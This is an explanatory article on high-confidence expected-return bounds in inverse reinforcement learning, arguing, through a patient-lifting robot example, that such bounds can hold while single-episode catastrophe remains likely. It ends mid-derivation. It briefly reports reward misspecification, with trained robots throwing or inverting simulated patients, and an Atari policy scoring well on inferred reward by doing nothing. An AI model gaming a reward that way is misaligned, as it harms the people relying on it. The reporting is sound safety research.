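# Expected-return bounds and the probability of catastrophe in a single episode

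## What are expected return, inferred reward and catastrophe probability?

An expected-return bound is a guarantee about the average performance of a machine that has learned a task. It limits, at a stated level of confidence, how far that average falls short of the best achievable one. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents (robots, vehicles, programs) take a series of actions and collect numerical rewards. The bounds discussed here apply when nobody writes the rewards down and the agent has to estimate them by watching an expert. People most want such guarantees where a mistake can injure someone. In those settings, a hospital or regulator needs to know more than the average, because a single run of the task can end in disaster.

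In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) motivate their bound with the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed by watching experts. They argue that someone should bound the gap between the robot's performance and the best possible performance before the robot goes into service. If the gap is too wide, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

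That robot was a thought experiment in 2017, but it is now closer to reality. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a robot trained from demonstrations to help people stand up and to lift and move them. Most of the work took place in simulation, with a first standing-up trial on one able-bodied volunteer. A month later, *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reported the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot without human intervention. Falls from ordinary mechanical lifts have already caused head traumas, fractures and deaths, according to *Patient Lifts*, safety advice from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

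### States, actions, policies and episodes

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the robot's joints and the positions of the patient, bed and wheelchair. An *action* is what the robot does next. For the humanoid of Miller and colleagues, an action is a small adjustment to 35 joint positions, and the robot takes thirty actions a second. Each action leads to a new state, with some randomness because patients shift their weight and sheets slip. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

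An *episode* is one run of the task, from its starting state to its end. In Miller and colleagues' simulations, an episode stops early if the robot tips over or drops the person.

One policy can produce many different episodes, because patients differ in weight, beds differ in height, and contact between bodies is hard to predict. When Miller and colleagues replayed a recorded motion on the physical robot, with the same commands each time, some transfers succeeded and others failed. A full description of what a policy will do is therefore a probability distribution over episodes, and any single number that describes the policy is a summary of that distribution.

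### Reward and expected return

A *reward function* gives each state a number, higher for better. The *return* of an episode is the total of those numbers along the way, usually with a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive:

$$G = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t. The sum is infinite only for convenience, since every reward after an episode ends counts as zero. Discounting keeps the total finite and favours getting things done sooner. It can also greatly reduce the weight of late events. With γ = 0.99 and thirty steps a second, any event ten seconds into the lift, whether a success or a fall, has about a twentieth of the weight it would have had at the start.

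*Expected return* is the average of G over all the episodes that a policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Brown and Niekum write it as

$$V_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where π is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The notation carries both π and R because the value depends on both. Change the reward function and the same policy, producing exactly the same episodes, gets a different value.

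The designer of a reward function can easily leave out something that matters. Miller and colleagues trained a comparison robot without their other training aids and with a transport reward that measured only how close the simulated person had come to the wheelchair. A throw closes that distance as well as a careful carry does. They trained this robot five times on the longer version of the task, each time from a different random start. One resulting policy carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, one flipped the person through a full circle, and one succeeded.

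### Rewards as weighted features

Most work on bounds assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights, then the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), the sum of each feature value times its weight. Brown and Niekum point out that this assumption excludes few reward functions, since a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state.

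The assumption makes expected return simple to compute. The weights are constants, so they can come out in front of both the sum over time and the average over episodes:

$$V_R^{\pi} = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The quantity μ(π) is the list of *expected feature counts*: how much of each feature a typical episode accumulates, after discounting.

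An invented version of the lifting task has three features. The first is 1 whenever the robot is holding the patient securely, the second is 1 whenever its grip is painfully tight, and the third is 1 whenever the patient is on the floor. Their weights are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. If a policy's expected counts for these features are 40, 5 and 0.01, its expected return is 12 − 1 − 0.005 = 10.995.

The counts, unlike the weights, depend on the policy and on how the world responds to it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same split without assuming particular features. It records how often, with discounting, a policy passes through each possible step from one state to the next. To compute the expected return, one first turns the policy into a table of these frequencies, without using the reward. One then multiplies each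 frequency by the reward for that step and adds up the results.

### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Writing down good weights for lifting a patient is hard. How many seconds of a painful grip are worth one second's delay? *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the weights from behaviour. A nurse guides the robot through several lifts, and the robot records the states and the actions taken in them. The algorithm then needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the nurse's actions relate to the reward the nurse has in mind. The simplest model is that the nurse acts perfectly. A more forgiving and very common one, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes:

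$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The model makes actions with a higher $Q^*$ more likely, and the number β sets how much more. The algorithm uses this model to search for reward functions under which the recorded actions would have been likely. The result is an *inferred reward*, and the robot can train a policy to maximise it.

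A robot can also learn without inferring a reward. Ban and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce recorded actions directly, using 957 demonstrations of standing up and 589 of lifting and moving. But an inferred reward can score any policy, including one that nobody has demonstrated, and without such a score there is no expected return to bound.

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every state has the same reward, all policies are equally good, so a constant reward is consistent with anything the nurse might do. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also doesn't change which policy is best, just as it makes no difference whether a price is in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial, and a convention about units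 removes the second one. Brown and Niekum, for instance, require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

Other ambiguities are more serious because the competing rewards express different preferences and the demonstrations happen to fit them all. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations fit every move. An observer could distinguish them by rebuilding the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, and then watching whether the agent goes to y instead.

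The same problem is more worrying in the hospital. Suppose the nurse lifts slowly and close to the body in every demonstration, and nobody falls. A reward function with a weight of −1 on a fall may fully explain those lifts, and so may one with a weight of −1,000, provided the careful lift is the best choice under both. The demonstrations show that the nurse avoids falls, but not how much worse a fall is than a tight grip or a delay. Finding that out would require situations in which safety conflicts with comfort or speed, and hospitals won't stage many of those with patients.

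Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the robot uses the reward in the same environment where it learned it. They find no such guarantee for a new environment, and a heavier patient or a different bed may well count as one. Separately, even slightly wrong assumptions about the discount factor or how the world responds to actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

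Many algorithms pick a single reward from the candidate rewards by some further rule, such as choosing the one that favours the demonstrated behaviour over its alternatives by the widest margin (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*). Brown and Niekum instead keep a range of rewards, each with a probability, and build their bound from that range.

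### Catastrophe probability

A *catastrophe* is an outcome so severe that one occurrence counts as failure, whatever happens in other episodes. For the lifting robot, let it be a patient on the floor. The states in which this has happened form the *failure set*, F. The *catastrophe probability* of a policy is the chance that a single episode enters that set at any point before it ends:

$$p_{\text{cat}}(\pi) = P(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \mid \pi)$$

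Similar definitions appear throughout the literature on safe learning. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses essentially this formula for the probability of reaching a hazardous region. *SMARLA* (2023), a paper on monitoring learned agents, calls an episode unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) defines safety as a low probability of entering a known set of unsafe states, and its problem statement leaves the reward function almost entirely unspecified.

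They can do so because the formula for catastrophe probability contains no reward. Suppose that the invented policy's count of 0.01 for "patient on the floor" comes from one episode in a hundred, each adding a count of 1. Raising the penalty on that feature from 0.5 to 500, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the policy's expected return from 10.995 to 6. The robot's behavior doesn't change, so it still drops one patient in a hundred. Only a change to the policy or to the world (a better grip, lighter patients, a lower bed) would alter that rate.

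Someone also has to judge which outcomes belong in the failure set. In its humanoid experiments, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines a catastrophic failure as any state in which the simulated body's head is below a fixed height. A different threshold would give a different probability. But the judgement is narrow, because it requires deciding only which outcomes are intolerable, not how to weigh them against everything else.

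The boundary also separates catastrophes from ordinary failures. In simulation, Ban and colleagues' robot completed 95.7% of its standing-up episodes and 74.0% of its lift-and-move episodes. The failures they illustrate include a person left half-standing and a person who could not reach the robot's handle because its arms were in the wrong place. These are not catastrophes such as a patient falling to the floor, so a 74% success rate does not imply a 26% probability of catastrophe.

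An average can measure the probability of catastrophe. Uesato and colleagues define the failure probability by scoring an episode 1 if it contains a catastrophic failure and 0 if it does not, then averaging over the starting conditions and all the randomness in the agent and its surroundings. This is the undiscounted expected return for a reward function that gives 1 on the first entry into the failure set and 0 otherwise. Even the expected count of "patient on the floor" differs from this probability. A count of 0.01 might come from one episode in a hundred, as above, or from one in a thousand if each fallen patient lies there long enough to add 10 to the count.

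Expected return under an inferred reward is a different average. It combines falls with comfort and speed, discounts later events, and uses weights that the demonstrations only partly determine. Even if a bound certifies that this average is close to the best possible, the hospital may still know little about the worst run.

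## What does a high-confidence bound on expected return certify?

Brown and Niekum's method takes a set of demonstrations and a policy and returns an upper limit on the policy loss. *Policy loss* is the best achievable expected return minus the evaluated policy's expected return, under the same reward function. The hospital doesn't know the nurse's reward function, so it can't compute the loss directly. Instead, the method computes the loss under many reward functions that fit the demonstrations and reports a value near the high end of the results.

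### Computing the bound

The calculation starts from the Boltzmann-rational model of the demonstrator, also called a softmax model. Brown and Niekum write its parameter as c and treat it as the degree of confidence that the demonstrator acts optimally. The probability of a whole set of demonstrations D under a candidate reward R is a product over every recorded pair of state and action:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{cQ_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{cQ_R^*(s,b)}}$$

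Suppose the demonstrator can choose between two actions whose expected returns differ by 0.1. Under the model, the two actions are equally likely when c = 0. The better action is about 2.7 times as likely as the other when c = 10, about 148 times when c = 50, and about 22,000 times when c = 100. At high values of c, a single recorded action can almost rule out every reward function under which that action was a mistake.

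Multiplying this likelihood by a prior (the probabilities of the candidate rewards before seeing any demonstrations) gives the posterior over rewards, up to a constant factor. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior over all weight vectors whose entries' absolute values add up to 1. This constraint fixes the scale of the loss, which would otherwise double if every weight doubled.

The posterior has no simple formula, so the method samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights. At each step the algorithm shifts a little weight between features, solves for the best policy under the new weights, and computes how probable the demonstrations are given those weights. It then moves to the new weights or stays where it is, by a rule that makes the walk spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In their grid-world experiments, Brown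 and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and kept every twentieth step after that, which left 495 samples.

Each sampled reward $R_i$ yields one policy loss:

$$Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}$$

The best policy in this formula is the best one for that sample. The invented lifting robot had expected counts of 40 for a secure hold, 5 for a painful grip and 0.01 for a patient on the floor. Suppose the only alternative is a gentler policy with counts of 38, 1 and 0.01. Under weights of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5, the robot's policy earns 10.995 and the gentler one earns 11.195, so the robot's policy has a loss of 0.2. Under weights of 0.6, −0.1 and −0.3, the robot's policy is better, so its loss is 0.

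The algorithm then sorts the losses from smallest to largest. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest is a natural estimate of the 0.95 quantile, or value at risk. But that estimate will fall below the true quantile about half the time, so a cautious bound has to come from further up the list. How much further? Each sampled loss has a 0.95 chance of lying below the true quantile, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a heavily biased coin. Brown and Niekum approximate this with a normal distribution and pick the loss at position

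$$j = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where N is the number of samples, α the quantile, 1 − δ the confidence level, and $z_{1-\delta}$ the matching point of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for 95%). The brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 samples, a 0.95 quantile and 95% confidence,

$$j = \lceil 950 + 1.645 \times 6.892 - 0.5 \rceil = \lceil 960.84 \rceil = 961$$

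The bound is the 961st smallest loss. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later switched to the exact binomial distribution, which gives the 962nd, so the approximation changes the result very little here. At extreme quantiles, fewer losses lie above the bound. With 495 samples and a 0.99 quantile, the formula picks the 494th smallest loss, which is the second largest.

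### The certificate in words

Call the 961st loss b. The certificate then reads:

*With 95% confidence in the sampling, at least 95% of the posterior probability lies on reward functions under which the policy's expected return is within b of the best achievable.*

The expected return in that sentence is an average over episodes. The algorithm takes this average before it compares or sorts anything, so the list of 1,000 losses doesn't show how episodes differ.

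The 95% of posterior probability is a quantile over rewards, so it reflects uncertainty about what the nurse wants. The bound b would be the same whether the 39 losses above it were slightly larger or many times larger. Brown and Niekum suggest that users choose α partly according to the possibility of catastrophic failure, but raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the bound cover less plausible rewards, not rarer episodes.

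The 95% confidence applies only to the sampling from the posterior. A longer random walk brings the bound closer to the posterior's true quantile without new data, but narrowing the posterior itself requires more demonstrations.

A slide from a 2018 talk by Brown and Niekum shortens this guarantee to "I'm 95% confident my performance is ε-close to optimal." A listener could easily take that to mean that 95 out of 100 runs will go almost perfectly, but the method doesn't assess how individual episodes turn out.

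### Earlier guarantees

Bounds for learning from demonstrations existed before this one, and they needed no posterior at all. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the learner match the expert's expected feature counts. If the two lists of counts lie within a distance ε of each other, then for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

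$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $\mu_E$ is the expert's list. The learner never has to discover which weights are the right ones. It does have to estimate the expert's counts from a finite number of demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng prove that, for d features, this many are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ:

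$$m \ge \frac{2d}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

Here the probability is over the random sampling of the demonstrations. The guarantee holds for every reward in the class and needs no model of how the expert chooses actions, but it compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy. Syed and Schapire (2007) remark in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that a learner that matches a poor expert will do almost as badly.

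Syed and Schapire's own method treats the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert, and the learner looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, the resulting policy can beat the expert. The guarantee is one-sided: the learner does at least as well as the expert, minus ε. Leaving aside approximation errors, it requires

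$$m \ge \frac{18}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The factor d in front has gone, which helps greatly with hundreds of features. With fewer than nine, Abbeel and Ng's formula asks for less.

Both formulas require very large numbers because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value and assumes almost nothing about the data except a known range.

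Brown and Niekum also derive a simpler worst-case bound as a baseline, which puts all the weight on the one feature where the policy and the demonstrations differ most. If the nurse's counts were those of the gentler lifting policy, the differences would be 2, 4 and 0, and the bound would be 4, the loss under a reward that depends only on the painful grip. The calculation ignores the likelihood of the demonstrations, so it includes this reward even if they make it very implausible. The bound limits the policy loss only if the demonstrator is optimal and the estimated counts are accurate.

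### The test on 200 grid worlds

Brown and Niekum compared the bounds on 200 random nine-by-nine grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The discount factor was 0.9, and each demonstration followed an optimal policy for 100 steps. For the comparison with Syed and Schapire's bound, the evaluated policy came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

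| Average bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile over rewards | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 quantile over rewards | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older Hoeffding-style bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10. The best and worst cells differ in reward by at most 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 an endless run is worth ten undiscounted steps. So the older bound tells the user nothing after one demonstration, and still nothing after nine. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that their method achieves with one. (Their formula as printed, with eight features, gives about 102 in place of 142.59 and about 11,800 demonstrations in place of 23,146. The gap is enormous either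 way.)

The accuracy figures are good, but the test conditions favored the method. Brown and Niekum drew each world's true weights at random from the same set over which their prior is uniform, and they paired perfect demonstrations with a high c of 100. When the true weights come from the prior and the model of the demonstrator is right, the 0.95 quantile of the posterior should, by construction, be at or above the true loss about 95% of the time.

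In a harder test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With c between 1 and 10, the bounds stayed highly accurate and were tighter than the worst-case baseline. With c = 50, they often fell below the true loss. At c = 50, the model puts the odds at 148 to 1 against a mistake that lowers expected return by 0.1, so the algorithm favors reward functions under which the mistake was the right action. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 is not an unusual choice. The user would see a smaller, more reassuring bound, with no sign that it was wrong.

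The bound was more reliable when the policy was bad. Brown and Niekum changed optimal policies to take a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the bounds were still correct in more than 95% of trials.

### What the certificate assumes

The gain over the older bounds comes from assumptions about the demonstrator and the reward. The stated confidence level allows for the finite number of samples and for no other source of error. The rest has to be true already:

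- The reward is a weighted sum of the features the robot has. If the nurse also watches the patient's breathing and no feature records it, no sampled reward will include it. Syed and Schapire add an explicit error term for missing features, and the Bayesian bound has no counterpart.
- The demonstrator pursues one fixed reward and chooses actions as the softmax model describes, with the c that the user has set.
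- The prior and the likelihood together give fair weight to the true reward. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, noticed that the softmax likelihood tends to favour "shaped" rewards, which pay out for progress along the way. A true reward that pays out only at the goal may therefore get too few samples.
- The robot knows the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the way its actions change the world, and it will work under those same conditions.
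- The random walk has run long enough to represent the posterior, and the samples it keeps are independent. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, which is why Brown and Niekum keep only every twentieth.

A hospital could check some of these, such as the starting states, with ordinary data. It would be much harder to check c or the completeness of the features, because both concern what is in the nurse's mind.

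### Later versions of the bound

The first extensions of the 2017 bound used it to decide which demonstrations to request and when to stop. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) computed a separate bound for each state and had the robot request its next demonstration where the bound was highest. Teaching ended once every state's bound had dropped below a chosen threshold. In a grid world with a barrier and sparse rewards, random requests needed about three and a half times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst loss below 0.01. A weakness of the rule, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a large loss from one state may come from a bad choice many steps later, where a demonstration would be more informative.

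Computing time was a bigger obstacle. The original random walk has to solve the decision problem again at every step, which is quick on an 81-cell grid but infeasible in a video game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with Bayesian REX, a method that learns from rankings of pairs of demonstrations. Candidate weights make a ranking more probable the further they put the preferred demonstration's total reward above the other's, and the algorithm can compute this probability without solving for a best policy. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas the older approach would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics processor to produce one.

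Bayesian REX instead gives a lower bound on expected return itself, without comparing the policy to the best one. Its "95% confidence" refers only to the quantile over reward functions, with no separate allowance for sampling error.

In the Atari game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues included a policy that did nothing and so survived until the emulator stopped the game. Its average predicted return across the posterior over rewards was 102.5, the highest of five policies, but its real score was 0. Its 5% quantile, which serves as the lower bound, was −1,557.1, revealing a bad policy that would have been selected on its average. In Breakout, the bound initially ranked two policies in the wrong order. A learned policy with a real score of 401 had a bound of −370.2, while a policy that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0 and a real score of 0. Adding one ranked run from each policy corrected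 the order. These experiments test whether the bound ranks policies sensibly, but they can't show how often it holds, because the predicted returns and the game scores are on different scales.

Trinh and colleagues made the policy loss easier to interpret by dividing it by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random, so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. A user can then ask for a loss below 0.3, for example, without knowing the reward units. In a study with 11 people, that threshold let the robot stop after demonstrations in about a quarter of the states. The participants' demonstrations were wrong 14% of the time in a grid world and 8% of the time in a driving game. In separate simulations, the robot declared too early that it had seen enough in fewer than 5% of cases, until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Above that level, false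 declarations became more common, which is a milder form of the problem with c.

Until recently, theorems about how many demonstrations such a robot should request assumed a perfect expert. Bajgar and colleagues proved the first one for noisy experts. They call a policy reliable if, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best. This criterion again places an expectation over episodes inside a probability over rewards. Their proof assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite and that the world's dynamics and the demonstrator's noise level are known.

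Other recent papers do not use a posterior. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) applies Syed and Schapire's approach to single-step problems such as answering a question. Its learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward consistent with several imperfect demonstrators. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set never grows. This removes the need to choose c, but someone must supply a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal.

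Outside inverse reinforcement learning, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a policy's performance on an unseen task. The guarantee accounts separately for the limited sample of tasks and the limited sample of runs from each task. Although the method uses data from individual runs, it uses them to compute a lower bound on each task's expected return.

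## Why can the bound hold while a severe failure remains likely?

Suppose for a moment that the hospital knows the nurse's reward function exactly. A quick, comfortable lift has a return of 10, and the best possible policy achieves one every time. Policy A is slightly slow and earns 9.9 in every lift. Policy B earns 10 in 99.9% of lifts, but in the remaining 0.1% it drops the patient and earns −90. The expected return of policy B is

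$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times (-90) = 9.99 - 0.09 = 9.9$$

Both policies have a loss of 0.1, so any bound on the loss that holds for one also holds for the other. A robot that performs 20 lifts a day performs 7,300 a year. Nobody falls under policy A, but under policy B the hospital should expect about seven falls in that time, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{7300}$, or about 99.9%.

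This happens because the bound averages over episodes, even though the hospital knows what the nurse wants and has done the arithmetic correctly. Having to infer the reward adds further problems: the stated confidence applies to reward functions, the loss depends on a severity that demonstrations barely reveal, and the comparison is with a best policy that may itself be dangerous.

### An average hides how often failures happen

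An average loss of 0.1 per lift can come from losing 0.1 in every lift, 1 in every tenth lift or 100 in every thousandth. The algorithm's average over episodes doesn't distinguish these cases.

Rare failures are also easy to miss when someone estimates the average from test runs. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives the example of a driver who earns more reward by speeding on almost every highway trip but occasionally crashes on a slippery road. In the paper's simulation, each run has 50 steps, and each step has a small chance of a failure that subtracts 100 points. As that chance falls from 5% to 0.5%, the totals cluster around the ordinary outcome and very few remain at the extremes. At 0.5%, about 78% of runs contain no failure.

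Brown and Niekum's original algorithm can avoid this sampling problem when it has a full model of the world, but later methods often can't. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) estimate a policy's expected return from a batch of episodes scored under each candidate reward. In a batch of 100 lifts, policy B has a 90% chance of dropping nobody. If that happened, its estimated return would be 10, and it would look better than policy A.

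Good performance and frequent accidents also occur together in experiments. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to train a simulated race car to reach a target among eight moving obstacles. Over 100 runs, the car reached the target 97% of the time and had a collision rate of 0.58. If each collision happened in a different run, at least 55 runs included a collision and still counted as successes. A version with an added safety term had a collision rate of 0.49 and a success rate of 95%. Yang and colleagues didn't compute performance bounds for these cars, but they describe such bounds as an indirect route to safety because the inferred objective can itself lead the robot into danger.

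Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, propose that a robot instead learn to match the expert's whole distribution of returns when the expert's attitude to risk matters. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one policy's returns would have to move to match the other's. For policies A and B, 99.9% of the returns would move by 0.1 and the other 0.1% by 99.9, for an average of about 0.2. This is twice the policy loss, but still small for a difference of seven falls a year.

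A stricter measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of returns. If a robot came within 0.0001 of policy A by this measure, it could drop at most one patient in 10,000. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a match can require an impractical number of demonstrations. In some tasks with 11 states and 10 steps, nearly a billion demonstrations still leave an expected mismatch of at least 0.18, even if the learner knows the reward and the dynamics. Their result covers the worst case for matching the whole distribution. Estimating the probability of one specified event, such as a fall, takes far less data.

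### The confidence level applies to reward functions

In the example of policies A and B, the reward is known, so every sample from the posterior is the same reward function and gives the same loss. The bound is therefore 0.1 at the 95% level and at any higher level. Policy B still drops one patient in a thousand, because certainty about the nurse's preferences doesn't improve the robot's grip.

Javed and colleagues distinguish *epistemic* risk, which comes from not knowing the right reward function, from *aleatoric* risk, which comes from chance in how the world responds to actions. Their method guards against epistemic risk by balancing average performance across the posterior against performance under the worst few percent of reward functions. But it still measures performance under each reward function by expected return, so its worst cases are unfavourable hypotheses about what the nurse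 wants rather than unlucky lifts.

The terms used in this research make the difference easy to overlook. Bajgar and colleagues write that errors in driving and robotics can have serious consequences, so policies need to be reliable, not just good on average. Yet their criterion for a reliable policy still concerns an average over episodes. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* defines "safety" as the probability that a policy's performance on a new task exceeds a chosen threshold. That probability is over tasks, and the performance on each task is again an average.

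*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for language models, using Student's t-test to put a high-confidence upper bound on the mean of a safety measure. The confidence level accounts for the limited sample, and the guarantee holds only if users' prompts have the same distribution as the training prompts. A model could satisfy a limit on the mean and still give a very harmful answer on rare occasions.

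### Demonstrations barely reveal how bad a catastrophe is

Now suppose the hospital has to infer the reward. The nurse values a drop at −90, but the inferred reward values it at −10. The expected return of policy B becomes 9.99 − 0.01 = 9.98, and its loss shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02. The loss of policy A is still 0.1, so the robot would now prefer policy B, the one that drops people.

If the true value of a drop is −990, policy B has a loss of 1. A careful nurse's demonstrations may fit all three values, and the bound then depends on how the posterior divides its probability among them. Suppose it puts 98% on −10 and 2% on −990. The 0.95 quantile of the loss is 0.02, and it would still be 0.02 if the second value were −990,000. Javed and colleagues criticise value at risk for ignoring the size of such rare losses. They prefer CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of the posterior, which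 here is 0.41 for the worst 5%. CVaR gives a much better warning, but a loss of 0.41 could also come from a robot that is merely slow.

Brown and Niekum's rule that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 also means that a fall can't have a weight of −1,000. For a fall to count a thousand times as much as a tight grip or a secure hold, those two weights have to be about 0.001, with nearly all of the total going to the fall. The uniform prior makes such lopsided weights very unlikely. With three features, the prior probability that a fall has a negative weight at least a hundred times the size of each other weight is about one in 10,000.

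The demonstrations can make the problem worse. In the invented lifting task, a tight lift accumulated four more counts of painful grip than a gentle one. At a weight of −0.001, those counts lower the return by only 0.004. Even with the confidence parameter c at 100, the softmax model would give odds of only 1.5 to 1 for a gentle lift over an otherwise identical tight one. A nurse who is always gentle therefore provides evidence against the reward function in which falls are a thousand times worse than anything else. The nurse may care about both, but the normalisation makes it hard for the model to represent a strong preference for comfort alongside an overwhelming aversion to falls.

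It also limits how much a fall can add to the loss. The invented lifting policy drops one patient in a hundred, so its expected fall count is 0.01. No allowed weight exceeds 1 in size, so those falls can add at most 0.01 to the loss under any sampled reward. Differences in comfort or speed can easily add a hundred times as much. Longer-lasting consequences count for more if the designer keeps the episode running while the patient lies on the floor.

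Discounting reduces the figure again. If the falls happen ten seconds into the lift, when rewards carry about a twentieth of their initial weight, the falls add no more than 0.0005. A discount factor can reasonably be used to encourage prompt work, but injuries are no less serious when they happen towards the end.

For a hazard that no feature records, such as pulling out an intravenous line, the limit is zero. More demonstrations can't correct this, because they only redistribute weight among the features the robot already has.

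The softmax demonstrator model also limits what the robot can learn about accidents whose consequences vary. Bajgar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the model depends on rewards only through their expected values. Suppose that one kind of fall always causes a moderate injury, while another usually causes a bruise and occasionally kills. If their average rewards are equal, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. The most informative risky situations may also be rare in naturally occurring demonstrations.

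### Learning severity from carefulness

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, consider robots that work close to people, where a designer can't write down a reward function that covers every injury. Inverse reinforcement learning may then be the only practical approach. Their central problem is that an expert avoids both catastrophic and merely undesirable outcomes, so the algorithm has trouble distinguishing them.

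Their solution is to give the algorithm signals of how careful the expert is being, and they find that these signals let it separate catastrophic outcomes from undesirable ones. A simple model illustrates why carefulness is informative. Suppose that a nurse acting with carefulness c succeeds with probability

$$1 - 2^{-c}$$

so each extra unit of care halves the chance of a slip. At c = 1, half of all attempts succeed. At c = 10, about one in a thousand fails.

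Suppose also that each unit of care costs the nurse a fixed effort k, and a slip costs L. Going from c − 1 to c units reduces the chance of a slip by $2^{-c}$, so it is worthwhile as long as $2^{-c}L$ exceeds k. A nurse who stops at exactly c units therefore reveals that

$$2^c k < L \le 2^{c+1} k$$

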